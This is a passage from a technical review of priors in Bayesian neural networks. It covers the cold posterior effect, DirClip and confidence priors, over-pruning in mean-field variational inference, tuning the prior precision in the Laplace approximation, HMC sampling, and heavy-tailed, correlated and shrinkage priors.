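This appears to conflict with the saturation account, in which wide priors lead to very confident networks. Data augmentation may explain the difference, since Marek and colleagues used it in their main experiments and the HMC study did not.

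They next tried a prior on the network's predictions for the training images. A Dirichlet prior has log-density

$$\log p(\hat{y}) = (\alpha - 1)\sum_{k=1}^{C} \log \hat{y}_k + \text{const},$$

where $\hat{y}_k$ is the predicted probability of class $k$. With $\alpha$ below 1, it favours predictions that give some classes very little probability. But the density grows without limit as any $\hat{y}_k$ approaches zero, and a network can push $\hat{y}_k$ towards zero for ever by increasing a single bias in its last layer. The prior over the weights is then improper, and so is the posterior. Marek and colleagues fixed this by cutting off each $\log \hat{y}_k$ at a floor such as −10 or −50 and combining the result with an ordinary Gaussian on the weights. They call this prior DirClip.

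With augmented CIFAR-10 images and $T = 1$, lowering $\alpha$ from 1 (a flat prior on the predictions) raised training accuracy from 88% to 99% and test accuracy from 89% to almost 94%, nearly as high as with a cold posterior. So high accuracy on this task does not require cooling, and a prior can provide most of the same improvement.

The DirClip prior favours confidence in any class, so a network that starts out wrong about an image can become more confident in the wrong class. With $\alpha$ below 0.8, sampling from a random start collapsed to 10% accuracy, and the sampler worked only when it began from a network that already fit every training label. The prior also favours tiny probabilities more than confidence. With three classes and a floor low enough not to matter, it gives a prediction of 50%, 50% and almost nothing a density about 300 times higher than a prediction of 99%, 0.5% and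 0.5%. As a result, the sampled networks sometimes gave the correct class of a test image almost no probability, and sampling needed about 200 samples to reach a log-likelihood that a cold posterior reached with 20.

Marek and colleagues also constructed a prior that rewards confidence directly, by making the density for each training image proportional to

$$\Big(\max_k \hat{y}_k\Big)^{1/T - 1}.$$

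When the network's top class is the correct one, multiplying this by the ordinary likelihood $\hat{y}_y$ gives the cold likelihood, $\hat{y}_y^{1/T}$. So if a network classifies the whole training set correctly, its cold posterior density is the same as its density under a Bayesian posterior at $T = 1$ whose prior is the product of this confidence prior and a Gaussian narrowed to variance $T\sigma^2$. The $T = 1$ posterior has too many local peaks to sample directly, so the cold posterior serves as a practical approximation to it.

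Aitchison's theory leads to nearly the same expression through a different argument. The probability that $S$ labellers agree on an image, whatever label they choose, is $\sum_k \hat{y}_k^S$. For large $S$, this is close to $(\max_k \hat{y}_k)^S$, which is almost the confidence prior at $T = 1/S$. An image's presence in the data set is evidence that its class is clear.

It is partly a matter of convention whether this factor is called a prior or part of the likelihood. It depends on the training images but not their labels, as the EmpCov prior does. But it has one term per image, as a likelihood does, so its influence does not fade as the data set grows. An isotropic Gaussian on the weights cannot express the belief this factor encodes, whatever its variance.

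### Opinion in 2026

The isotropic Gaussian has prominent defenders again. Sommer and Rügamer (2026), in *The Time for Sampling Is Now!*, a position paper at a leading machine learning conference, call it a reasonable and well-suited choice. They attribute much of the cold posterior effect to data augmentation and the choice of likelihood in classification, not to a flaw in the posterior. They argue that the simple prior may have useful regularising properties in overparametrised networks, and cite several recent papers that obtained state-of-the-art results with it.

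Their survey of recent experiments shows how much sampling has improved since 2020. A 22-million-weight image network matched a deep ensemble's accuracy of 77% and had a better log-likelihood, −0.77 against −0.99. On CIFAR-10, a convolutional network with 73 million weights reached a test loss of 0.31, against 0.56 for a method that averages weights along an ordinary training run. These experiments compare inference methods, so they show that Bayesian networks can do well at a scale HMC could not reach, but not whether another prior would have done better.

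*Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks*, also from 2026, still treats the cold posterior effect as a reason to question both inference methods and priors, and cites evidence that the effect depends on the architecture. Heavy-tailed priors have reduced it in fully connected networks, but neither they nor correlated priors removed it in convolutional networks trained with data augmentation.

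The effect also appears outside image classification. *Priors Matter* studies agents that learn to play small video games by using a Bayesian neural network to estimate the long-run reward of each action. Across five temperatures, with 50 runs at each, colder posteriors clearly went with higher scores. Human labelling cannot explain this, since the agents learn from rewards. An agent also starts with very little data, the setting where Noci and colleagues found the strongest effect.

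## How the prior affects approximate inference

Wenzel and colleagues blamed the prior for the cold posterior effect only after testing their sampler, because a poor prior or an inaccurate sampler can cause bad predictions. These causes are even harder to separate in methods that need less computation. Variational inference, the Laplace approximation and sampling use the prior at different points in the calculation, so the same Gaussian prior can lead to different errors in each.

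### The cost of departing from the prior

Variational inference replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution $q(w)$ and adjusts $q$ to maximise the evidence lower bound, or ELBO:

$$\text{ELBO}(q) = \mathbb{E}_{w \sim q}\big[\log p(\mathcal{D} \mid w)\big] - \text{KL}(q \,\|\, p).$$

The expectation measures how well networks drawn from $q$ fit the training data. The KL divergence is a penalty that grows as $q$ moves away from the prior $p$. The ELBO equals the log marginal likelihood minus the KL divergence from $q$ to the posterior, so maximising it finds the member of the chosen family closest to the posterior.

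In the mean-field version, $q$ gives weight $i$ an independent Gaussian with mean $m_i$ and standard deviation $s_i$. Under the prior $\mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$, the penalty is

$$\text{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\Big(\frac{m_i^2}{\sigma^2} + \frac{s_i^2}{\sigma^2} - 1 - \ln\frac{s_i^2}{\sigma^2}\Big).$$

A weight that keeps its prior mean and width incurs no penalty. The term in $m_i^2$ is ordinary weight decay applied to the means, and the remaining terms penalise any change in width.

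Suppose the prior and $q$ are both Gaussian, and $q$ keeps a weight's mean at zero but has a tenth of the prior's standard deviation. This adds $\frac{1}{2}(0.01 - 1 + 4.605) \approx 1.8$ nats to the KL term of the ELBO, or about 488,000 nats for all 270,000 weights of a ResNet-20. A perfect fit to the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images would improve the log-likelihood by only 115,129 nats over uniform guessing, so this $q$ would have a worse ELBO than uniform guessing with zero KL. That improvement would offset the KL from narrowing only about 64,000 weights, less than a quarter of them.

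The exact posterior also leaves most weights close to the prior, as the sampling experiments showed, yet it fits the data because its weights are correlated. Suppose the data determine the sum of 100 weights to within a tenth of its prior width. A correlated Gaussian needs to be narrow only along the direction of the sum, which gives it a KL divergence of 1.8 nats from the prior. A mean-field Gaussian has to narrow all 100 weights, which gives it a KL divergence of 181 nats. Mean-field inference therefore has to move much further from the prior than the exact posterior does to represent the same knowledge about the function.

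Putting a distribution on fewer weights can reduce the accuracy lost to approximate inference. In *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?*, Sharma, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) applied mean-field inference to a large image classifier, and its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 94.7%, compared with 95.6% for the ordinary network. When they gave a distribution only to the input layer, without retuning the settings, accuracy was 95.7%.

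### Hidden units that switch off

A mean-field approximation can avoid much of the penalty by leaving some hidden units unused. Trippe and Turner (2018), in *Overpruning in Variational Bayesian Neural Networks*, fitted a network with 50 tanh units to a small data set of Boston house prices. In 39 of the units, the distribution of the outgoing weight was concentrated near zero, and the distributions of the incoming weights had returned to the prior. Only the other 11 units affected the predictions. Trippe and Turner call this over-pruning.

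The KL formula shows why this is attractive. The data set has 13 inputs, so each hidden unit has 13 incoming weights, a bias and one outgoing weight. Narrowing all 15 to a tenth of their prior width adds 27 nats to the KL. Narrowing only the outgoing weight, to a hundredth of its prior width, adds 4.1 nats and practically disconnects the unit. The likelihood then no longer depends on the unit's incoming weights, so they can return to the prior, where they add nothing to the KL.

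The result was underfitting. The ELBO kept improving during training, but after an initial improvement the predictions got worse, even on the training data. Trippe and Turner also compared mean-field inference with a cruder version in which every weight has the same fixed width, so that no unit can switch itself off. The cruder version often predicted as well or better. On the house prices, the average log-likelihood of a test example was −2.54 with fixed widths, −2.62 with learned widths, and −2.89 when they also allowed correlations within each layer. HMC reached −2.27. (The correlated version could not use a noise-reduction technique that helped the other two, so part of its shortfall may come from the optimisation.)

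To find out whether the prior or the optimiser was responsible, they drew a network with 50 hidden units from the prior and generated data from it, so the prior was correct. They started the optimisation at the true weights with very small variances. Many units still switched off, and the resulting functions consisted of a few steps, one for each remaining unit. With 5 training points, the posterior should be very wide for most outgoing weights, but the approximation was tightly concentrated at zero. The problem shrank as they increased the data to 25 and then 100 points.

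The simulation shows that switched-off units do not reflect what the data and the prior jointly imply. A smaller network is still convenient, and some researchers have described switching off units as useful sparsity. Trippe and Turner cite a network for handwritten digits in which removing 98% of the weights raised the error only from 1.24% to 1.39%.

### Wide mean-field networks return to the prior

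Over-pruning gets worse as networks get wider. In *Wide Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data*, Coker, Bruinsma and colleagues (2022) proved that the predictions of the best mean-field approximation converge to the prior predictive as the width grows, so in the limit they retain nothing learned from the data. The exact posterior instead converges to the posterior of a Gaussian process, which does fit the data, as Hron and colleagues had shown.

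The linear network from earlier shows how this happens. Take

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{M}}\sum_{j=1}^{M} v_j w_j x$$

with standard normal priors on all the weights, and suppose the data call for a slope of 1. Under a mean-field $q$, the two weights of a unit are independent, so the average slope is $\frac{1}{\sqrt{M}}\sum_j \mathbb{E}[v_j]\,\mathbb{E}[w_j]$. To make this 1, the products of the means must add up to $\sqrt{M}$. The penalty on two means is at least the absolute value of their product, so the total penalty is at least $\sqrt{M}$ nats. That is 10 nats for 100 units and 1,000 nats for a million units. What the data can gain from the right slope does not change with width, so beyond some width the best mean-field solution leaves the average slope at zero.

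A distribution that allowed correlations could leave all the means at zero and give $v_j$ and $w_j$ a correlation of $1/\sqrt{M}$. The average slope is then also 1, and the total KL divergence from the prior is about half a nat at any width.

The proof for nonlinear networks has three steps:

1. If the activation function is odd, meaning $\phi(-z) = -\phi(z)$, a hidden unit whose incoming weights have mean zero also has an average output of zero. Changing the average prediction therefore requires nonzero means in every layer, and the change is at most a constant times a power of the KL divergence, divided by $\sqrt{M}$.
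2. The best $q$ has an ELBO at least as high as the prior's own. This bounds its KL divergence by a number that depends on the data but not on the width, so the mean and the variance of the predictions both converge to their prior values.
3. With Gaussian noise of fixed variance, the expected log-likelihood depends only on that mean and variance. The best $q$ therefore has less and less to gain from leaving the prior, and its KL divergence goes to zero.

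The theorem holds for any depth and any fixed data set. The activation function must have bounded slope and be odd up to a constant offset, so tanh and the logistic function both qualify. Coker and colleagues proved that the whole predictive distribution converges for a Gaussian likelihood, but for logistic and Student-t likelihoods they proved only that the mean and variance converge.

ReLU networks can avoid returning to the prior as they widen, because a ReLU unit's average output under the prior is positive and depends on the input. Shifting the mean of every outgoing weight by $1/\sqrt{M}$ changes the average function by an amount that does not shrink with width, and adds only half a nat in total to the KL divergence. Coker and colleagues used this to construct a data set on which a ReLU network never returns to the prior. But in their experiments on real and synthetic regression data,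 wider ReLU networks fitted the data worse, whether or not they were approaching the prior.

The guarantee is weak for networks of ordinary size. For it to hold, the width has to grow faster than the square of the number of training examples with one hidden layer, and faster than the fourth power with three. In practice, the effect appears at smaller widths. In a test with two training points, at $+1$ and $-1$, networks with more than about 1,000 units predicted a mean within about 0.01 of zero.

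The theorem and Trippe and Turner's simulation show that the Gaussian prior is a poor match for mean-field inference in a large network. They aren't evidence that the prior misstates beliefs, since the exact posterior under the same prior learns from the data. One response is to compute the KL divergence between distributions over functions instead of weights, an approach that belongs with priors stated over functions.

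### Weakening the penalty

A simpler remedy is to multiply the KL term by a temperature $T$ below 1, which is equivalent to raising the likelihood to the power $1/T$ while leaving the prior unchanged. Practitioners often do this, but choosing $T$ is difficult. Zhang and Randrianarisoa (2026), in *The Impact of Likelihood Tempering on the Limiting Predictive Moments*, worked out how quickly $T$ must fall as the network widens, for linear networks with one hidden layer.

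For these networks, they proved that the best mean-field solution gives at most one hidden unit nonzero means, however many units there are. They then let $T$ shrink in proportion to a power of the width $M$ and calculated the limiting prediction. In their numerical example, with 40 training points, the results at one test input were:

| Inference | Mean prediction | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Prior, no data | 0 | 0.50 |
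| Exact posterior | 1.03 | 0.25 |
| Mean-field, $T \propto M^{-1/4}$ | 0 | 0.50 |
| Mean-field, $T \propto M^{-1/2}$ | 1.03 | 0.50 |
| Mean-field, $T \propto M^{-3/4}$ | 2.05 | 0.50 |
| Mean-field, $T \propto M^{-1}$ | 2.05 | 0.25 |
| Mean-field, $T \propto M^{-5/4}$ | 2.05 | 0 |

The constants of proportionality are set to match the exact mean in the $M^{-1/2}$ row and the exact variance in the $M^{-1}$ row. No schedule of this form matches both. The mean starts to move at $M^{-1/2}$ because the penalty for a given slope grows like $\sqrt{M}$. Matching the variance requires $M^{-1}$ because the variance is spread over all the units, and the data only weakly favor narrowing each unit's distribution.

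The value 2.05 is the least-squares prediction, which uses no prior. So a temperature low enough to correct the variance also removes the prior's effect on the mean. Earlier work recommended $T$ of around $1/M$, which in this setting corrects the error bars at best and still leaves the prediction wrong. Whether nonlinear networks behave the same way is still an open question.

Odgers, Riegler and colleagues (2026) show in *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* that, in Bayesian linear regression, mean-field inference makes error bars too small for the weights, as its reputation suggests, but not for predictions on inputs like the training data. In that model the mean-field mean is exact, and only the variances are wrong.

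Suppose that every weight has prior variance 1, and that all the training inputs lie along a single direction that involves every weight equally. If the data raise the precision (the inverse of the variance) along this direction from 1 to 100, the exact variance of a prediction for an input of length 1 in this direction is 0.01. Mean-field inference sets each weight's variance to the inverse of the matching diagonal entry of the posterior precision matrix, which for $P$ weights is

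$$\frac{1}{1 + 99/P}.$$

The predicted variance is 0.02 with 2 weights and 0.91 with 1,024 weights, which is only slightly lower than before seeing any data. Odgers and colleagues prove that when the prior is an isotropic Gaussian, the mean-field variance averaged over the training inputs is never smaller than the exact variance. The mean-field variance tends to be too small for inputs in directions that the data do not cover.

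Their result adds another explanation for the cold posterior effect. In this linear model, cooling the whole posterior multiplies the mean-field variances by $T$ and leaves the mean unchanged. With 1,024 weights, a temperature of about 0.011 gives the right variance along the data. Cooling therefore helps even with a correct prior, a correct likelihood and no data augmentation. On real regression data with 500 fixed nonlinear features, they found that temperatures below 1 brought mean-field predictions closest to the exact ones for inputs like the training data. For unfamiliar inputs, the best temperatures were higher, often above 1.

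This explanation applies to mean-field inference, so it can't account for the effect that Wenzel and colleagues found by sampling. The evidence from real networks is preliminary. Odgers and colleagues trained two small networks on a sine curve, and the one with 512 units per layer had much wider error bars than the one with 16, although both fitted the curve reasonably well.

### Prior precision in the Laplace approximation

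The Laplace approximation uses the prior twice. Weight decay during training helps determine the centre $w^*$, and the prior's precision $\lambda = 1/\sigma^2$ then enters the covariance matrix

$$\Sigma = (C + \lambda I)^{-1},$$

where $C$ is the curvature of the negative log-likelihood at $w^*$. Along a direction in which the curvature is $\kappa$, the variance is $1/(\kappa + \lambda)$.

The effect of $\lambda$ therefore depends on how much the data constrain a direction. Raising $\lambda$ from 1 to 100 reduces the variance by 1% if $\kappa = 10{,}000$ and by 99% if $\kappa = 0$. *Tubular Riemannian Laplace Approximations for Bayesian Neural Networks* (David, 2025) describes these cases as data-dominated and prior-dominated. In a large network, nearly all directions are flat, so $\lambda$ sets the uncertainty in almost all of them. It also sets the error bars on unfamiliar inputs. In the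 linearised version of the method, which treats the network as linear in its weights near $w^*$, doubling $\sigma$ doubles the error bar for any input whose prediction depends only on flat directions.

The Gaussian extends as far as the prior in these directions, but the loss is usually flat only near $w^*$, so networks sampled from the approximation can have a high loss. According to *Riemannian Laplace approximations for Bayesian neural networks* (2023), predictions from weights sampled this way are usually poor, even for small models. Raising $\lambda$ after training helps because it pulls the samples back towards $w^*$. The same paper describes this adjustment as crucial in practice, although "not theoretically justified". A large $\lambda$ may therefore compensate for a Gaussian's poor fit to a curved posterior rather than show that the weights should be small.

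David instead replaces the single Gaussian with a tube-shaped distribution that follows a curved valley of low loss. The prior still determines the tube's length along the valley, giving a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{\lambda}$. On CIFAR-100, a tube around one trained network was about as well calibrated as a deep ensemble and needed a fifth as much training.

### Tuning the prior precision

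Users of the Laplace approximation almost always tune $\lambda$, because they rarely have a prior belief about its value. *Laplace Redux* (2021) introduced the standard software, which can tune $\lambda$ after training. The software's basic example loads a trained network, fits the curvature, chooses $\lambda$ by cross-validation and makes a prediction in a few lines of code.

The main alternative needs no held-out data. It chooses the $\lambda$ that maximises an approximation to the marginal likelihood. Writing $\kappa_i$ for the curvatures along the principal directions of $C$,

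$$\log p(\mathcal{D}) \approx \log p(\mathcal{D} \mid w^*) - \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w^* \rVert^2 - \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{d} \ln\frac{\kappa_i + \lambda}{\lambda}.$$

A narrow prior makes the penalty on $\lVert w^* \rVert^2$ large. A wide prior increases the sum, which measures how much the data had to narrow the prior in each direction. Flat directions add nothing. Setting the derivative with respect to $\lambda$ to zero, with $w^*$ held fixed, gives

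$$\lambda\,\lVert w^* \rVert^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \frac{\kappa_i}{\kappa_i + \lambda}.$$

Each term on the right is close to 1 for a direction that the data determine and close to 0 for a flat one, so the sum is roughly the number of determined directions. If that number is 1,000 and the trained weights have a squared length of 50, $\lambda$ is about 20 and $\sigma$ is about 0.22. In the two-weight ReLU example, this equation gives the formula for $\lambda^\star$ that Pal and Rai derived.

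The tuned values vary a good deal between tasks. *Low Rank Based Subspace Inference for the Laplace Approximation* (2025) lists the precisions that marginal likelihood gave on eight data sets:

| Data set | Precision $\lambda$ | Prior width $\sigma$ |
|---|---|---|
| ENB (regression) | 2.0 | 0.71 |
| Naval Propulsion (regression) | 4.3 | 0.48 |
| Red Wine (regression) | 6.5 | 0.39 |
| California (regression) | 8.8 | 0.34 |
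| ImageNet10 | 13.0 | 0.28 |
| MNIST | 18.9 | 0.23 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 32.7 | 0.17 |
| CIFAR-10 | 68.1 | 0.12 |

An orthodox Bayesian would object that none of these is a prior. The modeller had no stronger beliefs about the weights for CIFAR-10 than for ENB, and the 34-fold difference in precision appeared only after the labels had been used. The labels are therefore used twice, once to choose $\lambda$ and again to form the posterior.

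Choosing $\lambda$ by maximising the marginal likelihood is reasonable if the approximation to the marginal likelihood is accurate. With plenty of data, the result would be close to giving $\lambda$ a broad prior and updating it with Bayes' rule, so tuning one number on thousands of labels should do little harm. However, Pal and Rai note that nobody can compute the exact marginal likelihood for a deep network. The argument also does not cover the common practice of using one value of $\lambda$ for the covariance when the weight decay used in training implies another. The centre and width of the Gaussian then come from different priors, so it does not approximate the posterior under either of them.

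Choosing $\lambda$ on validation data is harder to defend as Bayesian inference, because the best value also depends on how badly the Gaussian fits. But according to *laplax Laplace Approximations with JAX* (Weber, Mucsányi and colleagues, 2025), tuning directly for a predictive score often improves predictions, while maximising the marginal likelihood takes less computation. The paper's results on noisy samples of a sine curve are mixed. With the full curvature matrix, gradient-based tuning and linearised predictions, the negative log-likelihood (lower is better) was 0.51 after tuning for that score and 0.90 after maximising the marginal likelihood. With only the diagonal of the matrix and a grid search, tuning for the score did worse, at 2.12 against 0.77. Maximising the marginal likelihood also tends to make the approximation overconfident on outliers, according to *Laplacian Autoencoders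 for Learning Stochastic Representations* (2022).

*Prior Predictive Matching for Bayesian LoRA* (2026) tests a way of setting $\lambda$ from the predictions that the prior implies. The model is RoBERTa-large, a language model, fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains small matrices added to the model's frozen weights. The method gave a better test log-likelihood than choosing $\lambda$ by marginal likelihood in all 35 runs with up to 1,024 training examples, and a better one than the MAP solution in all 46 runs. Finding $\lambda$ took at most 40 seconds, while fine-tuning took over half an hour. Searching for $\lambda$ on validation data was 0.03 to 0.09 nats better per example. Keeping the method's $\lambda$ and using the validation data to fit a temperature reduced that gap to at most 0.01 nats with 256 or more training examples. So a $\lambda$ chosen without validation data can come close to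 a tuned one, at least when the trained part of the network is small.

### Sampling

The prior affects how much computation a sampler needs, even though a sampler has no family of simple distributions that could fit the prior poorly. In their large HMC study, Izmailov and colleagues used a path length of $\pi\sigma/2$, where $\sigma$ is the prior's standard deviation. Under a Gaussian prior alone, each weight would move like a mass on a spring, and $\pi\sigma/2$ is the time it takes to complete a quarter of an oscillation. At that point, the weight's position depends only on its random starting velocity.

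The number of steps is therefore proportional to the prior's standard deviation. The film-review network, whose prior variance was 1/40, needed 24,836 steps per sample, while the image network, which had a wider prior, needed 70,248. At the same step size, a unit-variance prior would need about 157,000. For their temperature experiments on the film reviews, Izmailov and colleagues reduced the prior variance to 1/50 to save steps.

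Newer samplers need much less computation. Sommer and Rügamer report that, starting from a trained network, sampling now takes about as long as the training did. Their survey also includes an 11-million-weight ResNet-18, where sampling gave a log-likelihood of −0.26 per CIFAR-10 image against −0.30 for a deep ensemble. In the largest example, sampling covers 218 million of the 8 billion weights of the language model Llama 3. The sampled model recognised unfamiliar text better than an ordinarily fine-tuned one, scoring 0.95 against 0.80 where 0.5 is chance, but its loss on English text was slightly worse.

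Results like these are weaker evidence for the Gaussian prior than its defenders take them to be. Sommer and Rügamer acknowledge that in high dimensions a chain stays in a limited region, and they list posterior exploration as one of the two main unsolved problems. A short chain that starts at a trained network may never travel as far as the prior allows in the flat directions. Its good predictions may then depend partly on where it started, as a deep ensemble's do.

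Even very long chains may not explore the whole posterior. A common check is the $\hat{R}$ statistic, which compares the variation between independent chains with the variation within each one. It is close to 1 when the chains agree. In the HMC study, $\hat{R}$ was below 1.1 for 91% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10 and 98% of those on film reviews, but it was much larger for some individual weights.

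Sharma and colleagues re-examined the published samples. On the ordinary CIFAR-10 test images, all three chains chose the same class 90% of the time, but on some kinds of corrupted image they agreed less than 60% of the time. To estimate how much disagreement the limited number of samples would cause, they simulated extra chains by resampling one chain with replacement. The simulated chains agreed on more than 94% of images, corrupted or not. The real chains therefore differed far more than limited sampling would explain, and Sharma and colleagues conclude that none of them had explored the full posterior. The chains disagreed most on corrupted images, where the prior also affects predictions most, so they are a less reliable reference for exact inference on the images that would be most useful for judging a prior.

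### Comparing the approximations with HMC

Izmailov and colleagues also measured how closely methods that need less computation than HMC reproduce its predictions for the same ResNet-20. Agreement is the share of test images for which a method and HMC assign the highest probability to the same class. The distance between predictions is half the sum of the absolute differences between their class probabilities, averaged over images, so 0 means identical predictions. The HMC row compares one chain with the other two combined.

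| Method | Agreement, clean images | Distance, clean images | Agreement, corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 94.01% | 0.074 | 86.00% |
| Best stochastic-gradient sampler | 92.67% | 0.099 | 80.93% |
| Deep ensemble of 50 networks | 91.52% | 0.115 | 79.29% |
| Mean-field variational inference | 88.75% | 0.136 | 75.47% |
| One network, ordinary training | 85.48% | 0.190 | 72.01% |

Mean-field inference was further from HMC than a deep ensemble was, even though only mean-field inference explicitly approximates the posterior. Izmailov and colleagues therefore warn against judging true Bayesian neural networks by the performance of mean-field inference or stochastic-gradient sampling.

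Errors from approximate inference can be mistaken for the effects of a bad prior. A researcher who had run only mean-field inference on CIFAR-10 would have found it 2 points less accurate than the deep ensemble, and could easily have blamed the Gaussian prior. Yet HMC, also with a Gaussian prior, was more accurate than the ensemble. Izmailov and colleagues tuned each method's settings separately, so the comparison isn't perfectly controlled, but the difference is consistent with the mean-field failures that occur even when the prior is correct.

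An approximation can also make a prior look better than it is. On corrupted images, mean-field inference scored 75.4% and HMC scored 70.9%. The mean-field result alone would have given little reason to suspect that the Gaussian prior leaves a network vulnerable to noise in directions that never varied during training.

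## Priors modelled on trained networks

Nobody can say from first principles what weights a good network should have, but modellers can easily train networks that work and measure their weights. If the weights show a regular pattern, a modeller can build it into the prior, which then represents a belief about what successful training produces.

### Measuring trained weights

Fortuin, Ober and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian Neural Network Priors Revisited*, trained image classifiers with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and examined the results. They left out weight decay so that a Gaussian assumption could not shape the weights. They used three kinds of network:

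- a fully connected ReLU network with three layers and 100 units per hidden layer, trained on MNIST
- a convolutional network with two layers of 64 channels, 3 × 3 filters and one fully connected layer, also trained on MNIST
- a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10

The weights of the two MNIST networks had heavier tails than a Gaussian, and a Laplace distribution matched them reasonably well. For the ResNet-20, a Student-t distribution fitted to each layer had a small number of degrees of freedom, $\nu$, in the early layers and a much larger number in the later ones. A small $\nu$ gives heavy tails, while a large $\nu$ brings the distribution close to a Gaussian. The suggested explanation is that an early filter responds to a small region, so it has many weights near zero and a few large ones.

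A histogram that pools many weights can also look heavy-tailed when no single weight has a heavy-tailed distribution. If half the weights are Gaussian with standard deviation 1 and the other half Gaussian with standard deviation 3, the pooled kurtosis is 4.9, compared with 3 for a Gaussian and 6 for a Laplace distribution. Dead pixels could produce such a mixture in the first layer of an MNIST network, because their weights keep their small starting values while the others grow. The measurements are therefore consistent with both a heavy-tailed prior on every weight and a prior whose width differs between groups of weights.

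Fortuin and colleagues also treated each 3 × 3 filter as a vector of nine weights and measured how these varied together. Neighbouring weights were strongly correlated. In the first layer of the MNIST network, distant weights were negatively correlated, and in the second they were uncorrelated. In the ResNet-20, weights were correlated in every layer, more strongly in the later ones. The researchers found no correlations between channels, but their method could not have detected any in the hidden layers, because training can arrange the channels in any order.

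### Testing the patterns as priors

They compared the isotropic Gaussian with a Laplace prior, a Student-t prior with $\nu = 3$, and a correlated Gaussian prior for the filters. In the correlated prior, two weights in the same filter at positions $j$ and $j'$ have covariance

$$\text{cov}(w_j, w_{j'}) = \sigma^2 \exp\!\big(-d(j, j')/\lambda\big),$$

where $d$ is the distance between the positions in pixels. This is a member of the Matérn family of kernels. Weights in different filters are independent. With $\sigma = \lambda = 1$, the correlation is 0.37 between neighbours and 0.06 between opposite corners.

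The covariance raises the standard deviation of the sum of the nine weights to 5.0, from 3.0 if they were independent. A typical filter therefore responds 1.7 times as strongly to a patch of uniform brightness, but no more strongly to independent noise in each pixel. So the prior favours smooth patterns over pixel-level detail, much as EmpCov does by using the covariance of the training images.

For each combination of prior, network, data set and temperature, they ran five chains of stochastic-gradient sampling. Each chain made 2,700 passes through the data and produced 300 samples, of which they discarded the first 50. The main experiments took about 10,000 GPU hours.

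| Network | Pattern in the trained weights | Best-predicting prior | Cold posterior effect with that prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST | Heavy tails | Laplace or Student-t | Gone or reversed |
| Convolutional, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST | Heavy tails, correlated filters | Correlated Gaussian, by a little | Still present |
| ResNet-20, augmented CIFAR-10 | Correlated filters, heavy tails in early layers | Correlated Gaussian | Slightly stronger |

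In fully connected networks, the heavy-tailed priors gave lower error and better likelihood than the Gaussian at nearly every temperature, with a considerable gain at $T = 1$. This is good evidence that the Gaussian prior caused the cold posterior effect in these networks. The ResNet result is less clear, because the correlated prior helped a little at $T = 1$ and much more at low temperatures, which improved predictions but also strengthened the cold posterior effect.

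Copying a pattern from trained weights into the prior does not always help. The convolutional networks' trained weights were heavy-tailed, but heavy-tailed priors mostly gave worse predictions than Gaussian ones. In the ResNet-20 too, heavy-tailed priors weakened the cold posterior effect but gave worse predictions.

The results for uncertainty estimates did not match those for accuracy. In fully connected networks, the heavy-tailed priors gave worse calibration on MNIST. On Fashion-MNIST, they gave better calibration but were worse at detecting unfamiliar images. In the ResNet-20, the correlated prior clearly improved both calibration and detection, but only at low temperatures.

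The ranking of the priors stayed the same when Fortuin and colleagues changed the activation function, made the prior variance four times larger or smaller, and varied the depth of the fully connected network. But on nine small regression data sets, no prior was best overall. The chains there had $\hat{R}$ values of 1.5 to 2.5, so they had not explored the posterior. With mean-field variational inference on the ResNet-20, all the priors performed about equally badly, so this method could not show which was better.

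### Shrinkage priors

A heavy-tailed distribution often arises from a Gaussian whose width is itself random. The Student-t is an example. Shrinkage priors make use of this by giving each weight, or each group of weights, its own random width. The best-known one is the horseshoe:

$$w_j \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \tau^2\lambda_j^2), \qquad \lambda_j \sim C^+(0,1).$$

Here $\tau$ sets the overall scale, and $C^+$ is the half-Cauchy distribution, which is the positive half of a bell-shaped curve and has a tail so heavy that its mean is infinite.

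In linear regression with uncorrelated inputs, the posterior mean of a weight is its least-squares estimate multiplied by $1 - \kappa_j$, where

$$\kappa_j = \frac{1}{1 + z_j^2\lambda_j^2}$$

and $z_j$ grows with $\tau$ and with the amount of data about that weight. Under a Gaussian prior, $\lambda_j$ is fixed, so weights with equal $z_j$ shrink by the same factor. Under the horseshoe with $z_j = 1$, about 20% of weights have $\kappa_j$ below 0.1 and stay almost unshrunk, while another 20% have $\kappa_j$ above 0.9 and nearly vanish. The density of $\kappa_j$ is high at both ends, and its U shape gives the prior its name. The modeller is asserting that a few weights matter and most do not, without saying which.

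*Empowering Bayes with sources of uncertainty* (2026) describes a horseshoe prior in which all the weights into a unit share one scale, so the prior can switch off the whole unit. The paper approximates the posterior with a fully factorised distribution. Such approximations switch off units even under a Gaussian prior, so a sparse result does not show how much of the sparsity the horseshoe caused.

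The Dirichlet scale mixture prior, from *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks*, adds competition between the weights that enter a unit. The weight from input $k$ to unit $j$ has the distribution

$$w_{jk} \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\ \tau^2\lambda_j^2\,\xi_{jk}), \qquad (\xi_{j1}, \dots, \xi_{jp}) \sim \text{Dirichlet}(\alpha, \dots, \alpha).$$

The shares $\xi_{jk}$ add up to 1, so they divide a fixed total variance, $\tau^2\lambda_j^2$, among the $p$ inputs of each unit. With ten inputs, the average share is 10% for any $\alpha$. The standard deviation of a share is 21 percentage points for $\alpha = 0.1$, where a few inputs take most of the variance, and 3 points for $\alpha = 10$, where the shares are nearly equal. A cap on the widths stops the heavy tails from producing enormous weights, which would make sampling unstable.

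The modeller also has to guess how many inputs matter, because the scale of $\tau$ is set to

$$\tau_0 = \frac{p_0}{p - p_0}\,\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{N}},$$

where $p_0$ is the guess, $\sigma$ the noise level and $N$ the number of training examples. Someone who knows the task can have an opinion about $p_0$. But the formula also makes the prior narrower when there are more data, which is odd for a statement of belief about the weights.

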